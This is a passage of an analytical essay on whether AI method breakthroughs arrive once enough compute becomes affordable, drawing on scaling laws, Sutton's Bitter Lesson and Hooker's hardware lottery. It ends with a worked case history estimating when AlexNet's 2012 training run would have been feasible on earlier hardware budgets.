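# Do breakthroughs in AI methods arrive when the compute for them becomes available?

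## The claim, its three versions, and how each could be tested

Artificial intelligence (AI) has advanced partly in jumps, in which a new method overtakes its competitors within a year or two. In 2012 a deep convolutional network, a many-layered program that learns to recognise images from examples, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. It combined such networks with tree search, which chooses a move by exploring possible continuations and evaluating where they lead. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a language model that had learned to reason step by step through reinforcement learning. In this form of training, a system tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that earn a reward.

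One explanation for all three is that each method needed more compute, meaning more arithmetic operations, than researchers could get until shortly before it succeeded. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the best-known statement of the idea, Sutton (2019) argued that researchers keep building human knowledge into their programs, those programs plateau, and the breakthrough eventually comes from general methods that improve with more computation. Two decades earlier, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) had tied the pace of AI to researchers' access to faster machines. CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, wrote that AI breakthroughs "have come like clockwork" for a decade, largely because of growing compute.

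People who hold this view mean different things by it. The weakest version, necessity, is that the method could not have worked much earlier than it did. A stronger version, near-sufficiency, is that someone found the method within a few years of the compute for it becoming affordable. The strongest, forecastability, is that someone who watched the input trends (the measured growth of compute, spending, data and the quality of existing models) could have predicted the date of the breakthrough.

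Sutton's essay supports little more than the mildest version of the claim, because "eventually" gives no date. Hardware can pass the required level ten years before anyone has the idea, a situation forecasters call a hardware overhang. Even if ideas always followed quickly, a forecaster would still have to know, before anyone had made a method work, how much compute it needs.

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, ran into this difficulty in an early attempt at such a forecast, for human-level AI. He extended the growth of the largest AI experiments, which were then doubling in size every 3.5 months, until it reached estimates of the compute needed to simulate a human brain through childhood. The growth rate was measured, but estimates of the brain's speed ranged from 3×10^13 to 10^25 operations per second. At the low end, the milestone had already been reached; at the median,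 it was at most 3.5 years away; and at the high end, no government could pay for the necessary compute within ten years.

### Compute, its price and its uses

Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Hardware speed is measured in FLOP per second, and price-performance is the speed that a dollar of hardware buys. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) gives price-performance in inflation-adjusted dollars for GPUs, the graphics chips that became the main hardware for AI training. Its figures use theoretical peak speeds, which real programs do not reach.

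How fast price-performance grows depends on the period and the chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the average dollar has bought about 49% more AI-chip performance each year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar barely grew until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as a new generation of Nvidia chips took over. At 49% a year, a tenfold gain takes just under six years. An older Epoch AI study cites 7.7 years for ordinary processors, and Carey used 4 years for the long run and 12 for the years just before 2018. So if a method needs ten times the compute that a group can afford, and the group's budget stays the same, the wait could be from 4 to 12 years.

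More compute improves a given method in a fairly regular way. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to the compute, data or parameters (adjustable numbers) used in its training. A simple form is L = E + A·C^(−a), where L is the error, C is the compute, and researchers fit the constants E, A and a to a series of smaller training runs. If a is 0.05, for example, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the error above the floor E.

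Such a curve shows no jump, but one can appear where the curves of two methods cross and the newer method overtakes the older one. A new method's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same performance. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* separates methods whose gain is the same at every scale from scale-dependent ones, whose gain changes, and usually grows, with the compute. A method with a constant twofold gain would have beaten the older method on small computers too, so a shortage of compute cannot explain why it came late, unless its results at small scale were too poor to attract interest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), relying partly on extrapolation, attributes most of the algorithmic progress in language models between 2017 and 2023 to two scale-dependent innovations.

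Reasoning models have a further threshold, which is how capable the base model must be before reinforcement learning can improve it much. A base model is a language model that has been pre-trained to predict text but has not yet had further training such as reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning strengthens successes, so it has almost nothing to work with when the base model almost never solves a problem. Forethought thinks the method likely depends on scale for this reason, but concedes that there is no conclusive evidence. A base model's quality depends on data and training methods as well as compute, so it is harder to tell from hardware trends when this threshold is reached.

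Compute also has three uses that are easily confused: the final training run, the experiments that led to it, and running the finished system. Epoch AI defines the final run as only the one that produced the released version, excluding the trial runs that prepared it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the share of final runs at 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024, and at 12.3% and 22.6% for the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The final run's share of computing operations is probably somewhat higher than its share of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

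*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that one training run takes far more compute than one answer, but that the answers together consume most of the world's AI compute. The history has to include the compute used to run finished systems, because AlphaGo searches while it plays and reasoning models do much of their work while answering. A group might be able to afford to train such a system but not to run it.

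### Enabling compute, feasible date and lag

Testing the claim requires three quantities. Enabling compute is the least compute at which a method clearly beats the alternatives of its day. The feasible date is the first year a serious research group could afford that much compute. The lag is the time from the feasible date to the first convincing demonstration of the method.

Suppose, for example, that in 2000 a well-funded group can spend $100,000 on compute for a project, that this buys 10^17 FLOP, and that price-performance doubles every two years. A method needs 10^18 FLOP before it clearly beats its rivals. That is ten times as much compute as the group can buy, and price-performance takes 6.6 years to improve tenfold, so the feasible date is 2007. If the first convincing demonstration comes in 2010, the lag is three years.

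The answer is sensitive to these assumptions. If the enabling compute was 10^17 FLOP, the lag becomes ten years. If the final run accounts for only a tenth of the group's total compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, the project needs 10^19 FLOP in all and becomes affordable in 2014, four years after it succeeded. In that case, the group must have had more money than the example allows, or been lucky enough to need few experiments. Enabling compute excludes the experiments, so feasible dates will tend to be too early for the people who had to discover the method. A lag of a few years therefore doesn't necessarily mean that anyone was slow.

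The economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked Moravec, in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, whether progress followed the computer of the median researcher or the best machine that any AI researcher could get. Moravec replied that AI had never had the money for a supercomputer and that only a few exceptional fields had access to one, such as chess, whose programmers used machines being tested before delivery to the weapons laboratories. He then offered a toy model in which 1,000 researchers with ordinary workstations get enough computing power for human-level AI in year 20. If the same budget buys supercomputers for only ten researchers, they get enough power in year 14, though Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time.

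The gap between a state and a university laboratory is far wider. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* estimates the cost of a training run of about 10^26 FLOP, its figure for a current frontier model, on hardware from three dates. On ENIAC, the US Army's computer of 1946, the run would cost about $9 billion trillion in today's money, or 70 million times present world output. It would cost $12 billion on Titan, the leading supercomputer of 2012, and $105 million on chips at today's rental prices. (The post gives the first drop as 719 trillion-fold, but its dollar figures imply 719 billion-fold.) In 2012, a government or a very large company could conceivably have paid for the run, but a university group could not. "A serious research group" therefore has to mean something between the two, and the same thing in every case.

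### What each version predicts

| Prediction | Version under test | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The same idea fails to beat its rivals at smaller scale | Necessity | A rerun on an earlier budget succeeds |
| Performance rises with compute, and faster than that of rival methods | Necessity | The advantage is the same at every scale |
| Lags are short, a few years at most | Near-sufficiency | Compute stays affordable for a decade without result |
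| Several groups arrive independently at about the same time | Near-sufficiency | One group succeeds with nobody close behind |
| Forecasts from input trends, written beforehand, come close | Forecastability | Their errors are no smaller than those of simple guesses |

Some of these tests are easier to pass than they look. Nearly every deep-learning method improves with compute, so a method's improvement is evidence only if it is larger than its rivals'. Several groups may also reach the same breakthrough at about the same time because they all downloaded the same dataset or read the same paper.

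Failure at small scale is stronger evidence, but an early failure may only mean that the early researchers lacked some trick. A modern rerun has the opposite problem, because whoever runs it knows the tricks discovered since. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives some reason to doubt necessity as a general rule. It catalogues 36 innovations in two recent language models and finds that half could have been developed with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. But the catalogue covers the components of those models, and most components are not jumps.

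### Rival explanations

Sastry and colleagues list data, algorithms and compute as the technical inputs to AI, with people needed to produce all of them. Any of these could have determined when a breakthrough happened. They cite the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, as an example of the role of ideas, because the researchers who developed it had about as much data and compute as earlier researchers.

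MIT FutureTech argues the opposite, pointing out that many of the ideas came early. Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that statistics could predict the next piece of an English text. Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a simple artificial neuron, in 1957, and by 1962 he had built on it to discuss deep networks. Researchers found early versions of backpropagation, the standard procedure for training deep networks, several times before it came into general use in the mid-1980s. MIT FutureTech concedes that some key algorithms were still missing, but argues that these too would have come sooner with more compute, because impressive results would have shown which directions were promising and drawn people and money to them. Large text datasets also became possible only with cheap computers and the internet.

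This may well be right, but it makes the claim harder to test. If ideas and data are themselves products of compute, an idea that arrives long after the compute for it never counts against the claim. The remedy is to set in advance how long a breakthrough can lag behind the compute for it and still fit near-sufficiency.

For datasets, *Data-Driven Breakthroughs and Future Directions in AI Infrastructure* (2025) reviews the major advances, finds that compute, algorithms and data worked together in most of them, and predicts that the next one will come from better data. But a narrative review cannot separate the effects of causes that all grew over the same years. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) tries to separate them statistically and finds that better algorithms and better hardware contributed about equally. That result describes average progress, so it doesn't show what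 determined when any particular breakthrough happened.

Software and tools can limit how much a laboratory can use the compute it already owns. In the exchange with Hanson, Moravec recalled trying half a dozen ways to fit a robot-mapping program onto a Connection Machine, a parallel computer with 4,096 processors. He never got more than about 40 million instructions per second out of it, while the workstation on his desk ran at 20 million.

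Money is a rival explanation, but it is hard to separate from compute availability because the feasible date already depends on a budget. Budgets can grow much faster than chip price-performance. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget according to Epoch AI, while price-performance has not come close to tripling in any recent year. Forecasting a feasible date today therefore depends largely on forecasting how much investors will spend.

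Effort is harder to measure. Hanson objected that Moravec's best examples (chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting recognition) were fields that many AI researchers had long avoided because they thought processor speed limited progress there. They worked instead on problems where they thought progress was limited by the amount of knowledge in their programs. If they were right, fields where progress tracks hardware are a poor guide to the rest of AI.

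### Why any date looks inevitable afterwards

Research groups tend to use about as much compute as they can afford. Anyone who treats the compute used in the winning run as the amount the method required will therefore find that this amount became affordable just before the method succeeded, whatever the real cause. In the invented example, the winners of 2010 could buy about 3×10^18 FLOP with their $100,000. If they spent it all on the winning run and a historian takes that figure as the requirement, the measured lag falls from three years to zero. Only smaller runs can show that a third of the compute would have been enough.

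Steady growth also makes the link between compute and breakthroughs look stronger than it is. When compute, data and spending all rise every year, each passes some round number shortly before any event. And a list of breakthroughs leaves out the methods that went nowhere after their compute arrived, so it cannot show how often that happened.

Testimony from before the event avoids some of this. MIT FutureTech quotes Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr, who in 1990 looked back on thirty years of neural networks and wrote that the limited speed of computers kept such networks "relatively small". They could not have known what would happen in 2012, but their remark shows only that they felt the constraint. It would be much stronger evidence if they had also said how much faster a computer would need to be and what the larger network would then do better than its rivals.

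## Why more compute might lead to new methods

Most arguments that growing compute leads to new methods are informal and rest on historical examples, but one follows from scaling laws in a few lines of algebra.

### Crossing curves

Suppose an old method and a new one each follow a scaling law with the same error floor. The floor reflects how unpredictable the data are, so it shouldn't depend much on the method. The old method's error exceeds the floor by a·C^(−α) and the new method's by b·C^(−β), where C is the training compute. The new method does worse with little compute, so b is larger than a, but it improves faster as compute grows, so β is larger than α.

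The errors are equal when a·C^(−α) = b·C^(−β). Multiplying both sides by C^β and dividing by a gives C^(β−α) = b/a, so the curves cross at

C* = (b/a)^(1/(β−α)).

The compute-equivalent gain is C/C′, where C is the compute used to train a model with the old method and C′ is the compute the new method needs to reach the same error. The errors are equal when b·C′^(−β) = a·C^(−α), so C′ = (b/a)^(1/β)·C^(α/β). The gain is then (a/b)^(1/β)·C^(1−α/β), which equals (C/C*)^(1−α/β). It is 1 at the crossing, where C = C*, and grows as C increases.

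In a hypothetical case where α = 0.05, β = 0.07 and b/a = 2.4, the crossing is at 2.4^50, or about 10^19 FLOP.

| Training compute (FLOP) | New method's error above the floor, compared with the old | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 15% higher | 0.14 (it needs 7 times as much compute) |
| 10^19 | about equal | 1 |
| 10^22 | 13% lower | 7 |
| 10^25 | 24% lower | 50 |

A 50-fold gain in compute and a 24% cut in error are the same advantage in different units. The first figure looks more dramatic because the exponents are so small that even a slight cut in error takes a lot of compute.

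The curves of an old and a new method can cross only if their slopes differ, and researchers disagree about how often new methods have steeper curves. Sastry and colleagues state as a general rule that better network designs and training algorithms do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports different exponents for the Transformer and an older design, the LSTM, but also cites several studies that found little difference between designs.

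Even where they do cross, the new method pulls ahead only gradually. *On the Origin* cites an estimate that the compute of notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the new method in the invented case has only 3% less error a year after the crossing, and it takes about five years to have 13% less. If research groups adopted a method as soon as it became the better one, its first win would be narrow. A wide first win suggests that the method had been ahead for years before anyone tried it at that scale, or that someone had suddenly spent much more on compute than before. Forethought similarly argues that an improvement that gives a threefold gain today might give a hundredfold gain if nobody finds it until compute has grown.

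The way a test is scored can also make a small advantage look large. Sastry and colleagues note that performance on particular tasks can jump while the underlying error falls smoothly, and some researchers attribute part of this effect to tests that give no credit for nearly correct answers.

Forethought argues that growing compute also makes a scale-dependent method easier to discover, because researchers need less skill to make it beat the old one. The old method has usually been tuned for years. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) points out that once a class of models is recognized, it gets more follow-up research and tuning, which improve its results further. The first version of a new method is likely to be crude. If it wastes four-fifths of its compute, it wins only where the gain exceeds 5. In the invented case, that happens at about 3×10^21 FLOP, nearly 300 times the compute at the crossing.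 At 4.1-fold growth a year, reaching that level takes four more years.

Compute and tricks can therefore substitute for each other. The compute needed to make a method work depends on how well its inventors implement it, and falls as they learn to implement it better.

The crossing is also hard to predict from small runs. At 10^16 FLOP, a group would find the new method's error 15% higher. If it then measured the gap between the exponents as 0.015 instead of 0.02, it would expect the crossing at 10^20 FLOP. If it measured 0.025, it would expect the crossing at 2.6×10^18 FLOP. Compute would take about two and a half years to grow across that 40-fold range at the 4.1-fold annual rate, but nine years for a group with a fixed budget that relies on chips improving by 49% a year. However, a group that fits curves at several small sizes can notice the steeper slope before the new method overtakes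 the old one. *On the Origin* urges researchers to check for this, because a method that looks modest in small runs may be transformative in large ones.

### More experiments

Cheaper compute also lets researchers test more ideas, as Sastry and colleagues note. This can explain why a method came late even if it would have worked on a small computer. Suppose each experiment has an independent 1% chance of finding a version that works. The chance of at least one success in n experiments is 1 − 0.99^n, so a group that can run 10 experiments a year has about a 10% chance of success that year, and a group that can run 100 has a 63% chance. Denain and Wu estimate that experiments take up much of the R&D compute at AI companies.

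We can distinguish the two arguments by rerunning a method today with only the compute available before it was discovered. If the method came late because it beats older methods only with more compute, the rerun would fail. If it came late because researchers had too little compute to run enough experiments, the rerun would succeed, because it starts from the version that works. A successful rerun therefore shows that the method didn't need more compute to work, but it doesn't show that earlier researchers could have found it.

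Trial and error also makes a breakthrough gradually more likely each year rather than producing one at a set threshold, so even someone who knew the budgets and the odds exactly could give only a range of dates.

With a fixed amount of compute, researchers have to choose between more experiments and larger ones. A group with 10^21 FLOP can run a thousand experiments of 10^18 FLOP or ten of 10^20. In the invented case, every fair comparison at 10^18 FLOP would show that the new method needs about twice as much compute as the old one, but a single comparison at 10^20 would show that it needs about half as much. Forethought concludes that larger experiments help researchers find new methods only if the methods depend on scale. Otherwise, extra compute helps only by allowing more experiments.

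None of this helps if nobody is trying anything like the right method. Sutton thinks that was the normal situation in AI for decades.

### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton argues that most AI researchers work as if their computers will never get faster. On a fixed computer, adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program, and it always helps at first. But computation gets cheaper so quickly that far more of it becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes. The added knowledge is then a hindrance because it complicates the program and makes it harder to scale. Search and learning are the two kinds of method that seem to keep improving with more compute.

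Sutton's claim that knowledge-based programs plateau implies that the old method's error has a higher floor than the new method's. Once the new method's error drops below that floor, no amount of compute lets the old method catch up, and the compute-equivalent gain is in effect infinite. This claim is stronger than saying that the two curves have different slopes.

He supports this claim with four cases. In 1997, a program using deep search on special hardware beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods that used much more computation beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced programs that searched for edges and simple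 shapes.

These cases are good evidence about which kind of method tends to win. But Sutton selected them, and all four are successes.

Sutton's examples are weaker evidence about when new methods arrive. He writes that the researchers' efforts turned out to be wasted when massive computation became available and "a means was found to put it to good use", but the question here is whether that means is found when the computation becomes available. For Go, he adds that learning from self-play was also important, though it had played little part in the chess victory.

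Sutton's account of researchers' habits gives a reason to expect delays. People who plan for the computer they have, and who are attached to their methods, will be slow to notice that there is now enough compute for a more demanding method. If Sutton is right about them, it is more plausible that compute is necessary for a breakthrough and less plausible that it is nearly sufficient.

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, doubted that scaling would keep producing worthwhile gains. She noted that the number of parameters nearly doubled between two versions of the Inception image-recognition network, from 21.8 to 41.1 million, but accuracy on ImageNet rose only from 78.8% to 80%. Scaling laws predict small returns to each doubling, so these figures don't show that performance is about to level off. Her main argument is about the kind of hardware researchers have, more than the amount.

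### The hardware lottery

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is the neural network. An ordinary processor (CPU) can carry out any complex set of instructions, but its data must pass one after another through a single channel to and from memory. Neural networks mostly multiply big tables of numbers. That channel slows this work down, but the work splits easily into parts that can run at the same time, which GPUs do well. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

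A count of FLOP therefore isn't enough to estimate when a method becomes feasible. Suppose existing chips run a method at a twentieth of the speed of its rivals, and price-performance takes 7.7 years to improve tenfold, the older figure for ordinary processors. The same amount of useful compute then becomes available to the method ten years later than to its rivals. Every method has its own price-performance trend, so relying on the general trend can give a badly wrong date.

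GPUs gave neural networks the hardware they had been waiting for. Hooker considers this a fluke, because GPUs were designed for video games and film graphics. Anyone who tracked only CPUs would have missed this development. Someone who knew neural networks well might have foreseen it, because researchers had argued since the early 1980s that such networks needed massively parallel hardware. Parallel machines existed by then, but most suited the logic-based programs that dominated AI. A few promising neural-network chips came out in the 1990s but soon disappeared, because custom chips were too expensive without a consumer market.

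Software also held neural networks back. Until the mid-1990s, AI researchers favoured LISP and Prolog, which were good for writing logical rules but awkward for neural networks. Good tools for deep networks only started to appear in the 2000s.

If Hooker is right, hardware affects which method wins as well as when, and the winner may only be the best method for the chips available at the time. She gives the example of capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to handle rotated objects and the arrangement of their parts better than convolutional networks do. Capsule networks run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and Google's AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about Transformers, because chip makers now optimise their products for them, possibly at the expense of text diffusion, a rival approach that writes a passage by refining all of it several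 times.

Neither example shows that the neglected method would have won on other hardware. This is the weakest part of Hooker's argument, and she concedes that it is hard to establish. Her best-documented example of a method that lost out is neural networks, which later succeeded.

### Simultaneous discovery

If conditions determine when a discovery happens, several people should make it at about the same time, and they often do. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas catalogued such cases in 1922, and in 1961 Robert Merton argued that multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science and that it was single discoveries that needed explaining. *Progression of the Inevitable* names five inventors of the electric telegraph and four of photography, and notes that two scientists independently predicted Neptune's existence in 1846. According to Kelly (2010), the psychologist Dean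 Simonton combined several such lists into 1,546 cases and found the pattern one would expect if inventors were more or less interchangeable.

Multiple discovery is weaker evidence of inevitability than it looks. Suppose that many people work on each of a large number of problems, and that each person has a small, independent chance of success, so that the average problem gets one solver per decade. The number of solvers per problem then roughly follows a Poisson distribution. In a given decade, 37% of the problems get no solver, 37% get exactly one and 26% get two or more. So 42% of the solved problems have more than one discoverer, even though many problems go unsolved and are therefore missing from any catalogue of discoveries.

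Simultaneous discovery also doesn't show which condition had just been met, since the discoverers may have shared ideas or data. It would suggest that compute was the missing condition only if the groups had had the idea and the data for years but didn't succeed until their computers became fast enough.

Backpropagation was invented repeatedly, in 1963, 1976 and 1988 according to Hooker. The idea was apparently easy enough to find, but deep networks still took decades to become widely accepted, so something other than the idea was missing.

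Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) give the most sweeping recent version of the argument in *The future of AI is already written*. (This is Matthew Barnett, not the Barnett who catalogued the 36 innovations.) They wrote it for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy and so has an interest in people believing that nobody can stop automation. They argue that technologies form a tree, each depending on earlier ones, and that people discover this tree rather than design it, so inventions follow soon after they become possible. For example, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both discovered the modern process for smelting aluminium in 1886.

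They also partly answer the objection about shared ideas. When the Spanish reached the Aztecs in 1519, the two societies had been apart for more than 10,000 years, so they could not have copied from each other. Yet both had irrigation, currency, street grids, tax administrations and the concept of zero. But these similarities developed over thousands of years, so they are no guide to whether an AI method will arrive three years or thirty years after the compute for it becomes available.

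Their example from AI is more directly about timing. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that there wasn't enough compute to train a model at the level of GPT-4 until about 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. However, GPT-4 was a larger and better version of models that OpenAI had already built. The two-year gap therefore shows how quickly a company used newly available compute for a method it already knew worked, and researchers may take much longer to find a new method.

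Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, rejects this determinism and argues that people can steer which technologies they develop. Kulveit objects that such determinism ignores human agency, including the possibility that humanity will become better at acting together. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that bans and regulation can delay a technology. They also discount human cloning as a counterexample, partly because it has been feasible for only about one generation. That may be reasonable for a claim that a technology will eventually arrive, but a delay of a generation would refute a claim about when it will arrive.

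### When a promising method attracts the compute

Methods can also influence what compute becomes available. According to Hooker, a new chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and is profitable only if it stays in use for more than three years. Chip makers therefore design for methods that already have customers. The profits from deep learning have drawn start-ups and large companies into making chips for it. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises language researchers to write algorithms for hardware that isn't yet widely available, partly because this creates a market for that hardware.

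Growth in training compute fits this account too. According to Sastry and colleagues, the compute used to train AI systems grew roughly in line with chip price-performance before 2010, and the compute used for the largest systems has doubled about every six months since then. Better chips alone can't explain that acceleration. Companies also spent more, presumably in large part because deep learning had started to work. A chart of compute and breakthroughs rising together therefore can't show which caused the other.

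Cause and effect are easier to tell apart when the hardware was made for another purpose. Before 2012, GPUs improved mainly because people bought them for games and graphics, so their progress can't have been a response to the success of neural networks. Reasoning models are harder to judge, because AI companies bought much of the compute behind them after seeing what earlier language models could do.

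## Case history: deep convolutional networks and the 2012 ImageNet result

A convolutional network receives an image as a grid of numbers, one for each colour at each pixel. Its first layer slides small filters across the grid, and each filter gives a high number wherever the image matches its pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. The next layer slides filters over those results to find combinations of patterns, and so on until the last layer gives every possible label a score. The filters start out random, and backpropagation calculates how to change each number in them to reduce the error on labelled examples. Each filter has few parameters, but the computer has to apply it at thousands of positions, which takes a lot of the kind of arithmetic that GPUs do well.

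The ImageNet contest tested programs on photographs from 1,000 categories. Its main measure was top-5 error, the share of photographs for which the right label was not among a program's five best guesses. In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, of the University of Toronto, entered the network now known as AlexNet. Their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, reports a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, which relied on hand-designed image features. The winning entry averaged seven networks, two of which had first trained on the whole ImageNet collection of 15 million images. But one network trained only on the contest's 1.2 million images had an error of 18.2%, so averaging and extra data explain only about 3 points of the 11-point lead.

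The wide margin of this first win suggests, by the crossing-curves argument, that large convolutional networks would have beaten their rivals some time earlier if anyone had trained one on such a dataset.

### The ingredients and their dates

Most of AlexNet's parts were older than the ImageNet contest. Indiana University's *History of deep learning (and some videos)* dates the revival of backpropagation to 1986 and Yann LeCun's early convolutional network, which read handwritten zip codes, to 1989.

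| Ingredient | Date | Role in AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1986 (revival) | Trains all the layers together |
| Convolutional network for digits | 1989 | The basic design |
| Convolutional network on a graphics chip | 2006 | Makes large training runs affordable |
| ImageNet | 2009 (first contest in 2010) | Supplies 1.2 million labelled images |
| ReLU units | 2009–2010 | Speed up training |
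| Dropout | 2012 | Reduces overfitting |

A ReLU unit passes on its input if the input is positive and gives zero otherwise. The output of older units levels off at high and low inputs, where the slope is close to zero and backpropagation changes the weights very little. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that a small test network with ReLU units reached a given training error six times faster than one with older units. Dropout switches off a random half of the units in a layer at each training step, so that no unit can rely on particular others. This reduces overfitting, in which a network memorises its training images and does badly on new ones.

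Researchers had been running neural networks on graphics chips for six years before the ImageNet result. Kumar Chellapilla and colleagues at Microsoft ran a convolutional network on one in 2006. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng at Stanford used a gaming card to train a different kind of network with 100 million parameters, using an estimated 10^15 FLOP. Dan Ciresan and colleagues at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA trained a network without convolutions on handwritten digits in 2010 and turned to convolutional networks in 2011. By early 2012 their system misread fewer than 0.3% of digits, close to human performance, using about 4×10^15 FLOP.

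The Swiss group also won a 2012 contest for finding dividing cells in images of breast tissue. That network used an estimated 1.4×10^17 FLOP, within a factor of four of AlexNet's compute. So two groups won image contests with large networks on graphics chips in the same year, as near-sufficiency predicts. They weren't fully independent, though, because the Toronto group cited the Swiss work and noted that its own design was similar.

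### Pricing the run on earlier hardware

We can work out AlexNet's training compute from its published layer sizes. Labelling one image takes about 0.72 billion multiplications and as many additions, or 1.45 billion FLOP. Training on an image takes three times as much, because backpropagation needs about twice the arithmetic of labelling. AlexNet made about 90 passes through 1.2 million images, so the total is

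1.45×10^9 × 3 × 90 × 1.2×10^6 ≈ 4.7×10^17 FLOP.

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* uses the same figure. Training the network took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards, which together averaged about a trillion operations a second.

Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) combines training compute with GPU price-performance to estimate the cost of training runs. Its estimate for AlexNet is about $9 in 2020 dollars, though the true cost could be several times higher or lower. The estimate excludes experiments and counts only the share of the hardware's price for the few days the run took, whereas a researcher usually had to buy the whole machine.

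The table estimates both kinds of cost for earlier years using the long-run rate that Carey used, a tenfold fall in the price of computing every four years. The assumed price of the two cards is $1,000 in total.

| Year | Time for the run on $1,000 of hardware | Hardware that finishes it in 5.5 days | The run's share of the hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 5.5 days | $1,000 | $9 |
| 2007 | 98 days | $18,000 | $160 |
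| 2002 | 4.8 years | $320,000 | $2,800 |

A student with a desktop computer could hardly have done this in 2007 and certainly not in 2002. A laboratory with access to a big shared machine could have done one run even in 2002 using little of the machine's time. The smooth rate also leaves out the switch from ordinary processors to graphics chips. Someone who programmed graphics chips in 2007 might have done better than the table's estimate, while someone who stayed with ordinary processors would have done worse.

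### A grant-funded cluster in 2000

AlexNet's training run would have taken 33 days at the speed a real cluster sustained in 2000. The cluster, Bunyip, was a grant-funded set of Pentium III computers that cost $150,913. It trained a neural network at a sustained 163.3 billion operations per second, according to *92c/MFlops/s, Ultra-Large-Scale Neural-Network Training on a PIII Cluster*, a paper on the work that went online in 2019.

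The four-year rate gives 36 days for the same money in 2000, which fits well. At the older rate for ordinary processors, a tenfold improvement in price-performance every 7.7 years, the cluster should have finished in little more than a day. Counting the whole desktop computer, and not only its cards, might double the 2012 price, but that would lengthen the implied time for a tenfold improvement only from about 4 years to 4.5.

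The same formula gives a feasible date for any budget. The table below gives the approximate years in which a group could first have finished one AlexNet-sized run a month and ten a month. The Toronto group's two cards could finish about five a month.

| Hardware budget | One run a month | Ten runs a month |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 (a desktop) | 2009 | 2013 |
| $10,000 | 2005 | 2009 |
| $100,000 (a large grant) | 2001 | 2005 |
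| $1 million (a supercomputer grant) | 1997 | 2001 |

Every tenfold increase in budget moves the possible start date four years earlier, so the lag before the 2012 result ranges from zero to 15 years, depending on who counts as a serious research group. A group with $100,000 that wanted to experiment freely, or one with $10,000 that was willing to wait a month for each result, could have started in about 2005. That seems a fair central estimate and implies a lag of seven years. The desktop researcher's lag of three years is the most favorable to the compute explanation.

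Errors in the compute estimate matter less than the choice of budget. Epoch AI considers its most reliable estimates accurate to within a factor of three, equivalent to about two years at this rate. The estimate for AlexNet is probably more accurate, since anyone can recompute it from the design.

However, AlexNet used 4.7×10^17 FLOP, and the enabling compute was lower. Krizhevsky and colleagues also trained a network with half as many filters in most of its layers. Training it on one GPU took slightly longer than training the full network on two, so it used about half the compute. Its top-5 error was only 1.2 points higher, still far below that of the hand-designed methods. Halving the requirement moves every date in the table about 1.2 years earlier. Krizhevsky and colleagues reported no run with a tenth or a hundredth of the compute, so the threshold for their design could be much lower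 still.

Slow connections between computers point to a later date. Training adjusted AlexNet's parameters after every 128 images, about 840,000 times in all. If a cluster splits each batch among its computers, they have to combine their results at each adjustment, which can mean exchanging 240 megabytes for 60 million parameters. At ten seconds per exchange, communication alone would add more than three months. Bunyip's connections were slow, so its training method exchanged results rarely. Even though the GTX 580 cards could read each other's memory directly, the Toronto group designed AlexNet so that the cards communicated only in certain layers. A group in 2000 would therefore have needed a different design or a training method with much larger batches.

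Bunyip's builders expected large networks to succeed. *92c/MFlops/s, Ultra-Large-Scale Neural-Network Training on a PIII Cluster* proposes networks with millions of parameters, trained on a similar number of examples, for speech and face recognition. It identifies computation as the bottleneck. This is better evidence than Widrow and Lehr's 1990 remark because it specifies a scale and a list of problems. Bunyip's builders got the computation, and their longest run used about a fifteenth of AlexNet's compute. They also had plenty of data for one narrow task, a database of 9 million printed Japanese characters. But nobody had millions of labelled photographs yet, and the breakthrough in recognising photographs came 12 years later.

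### The dataset

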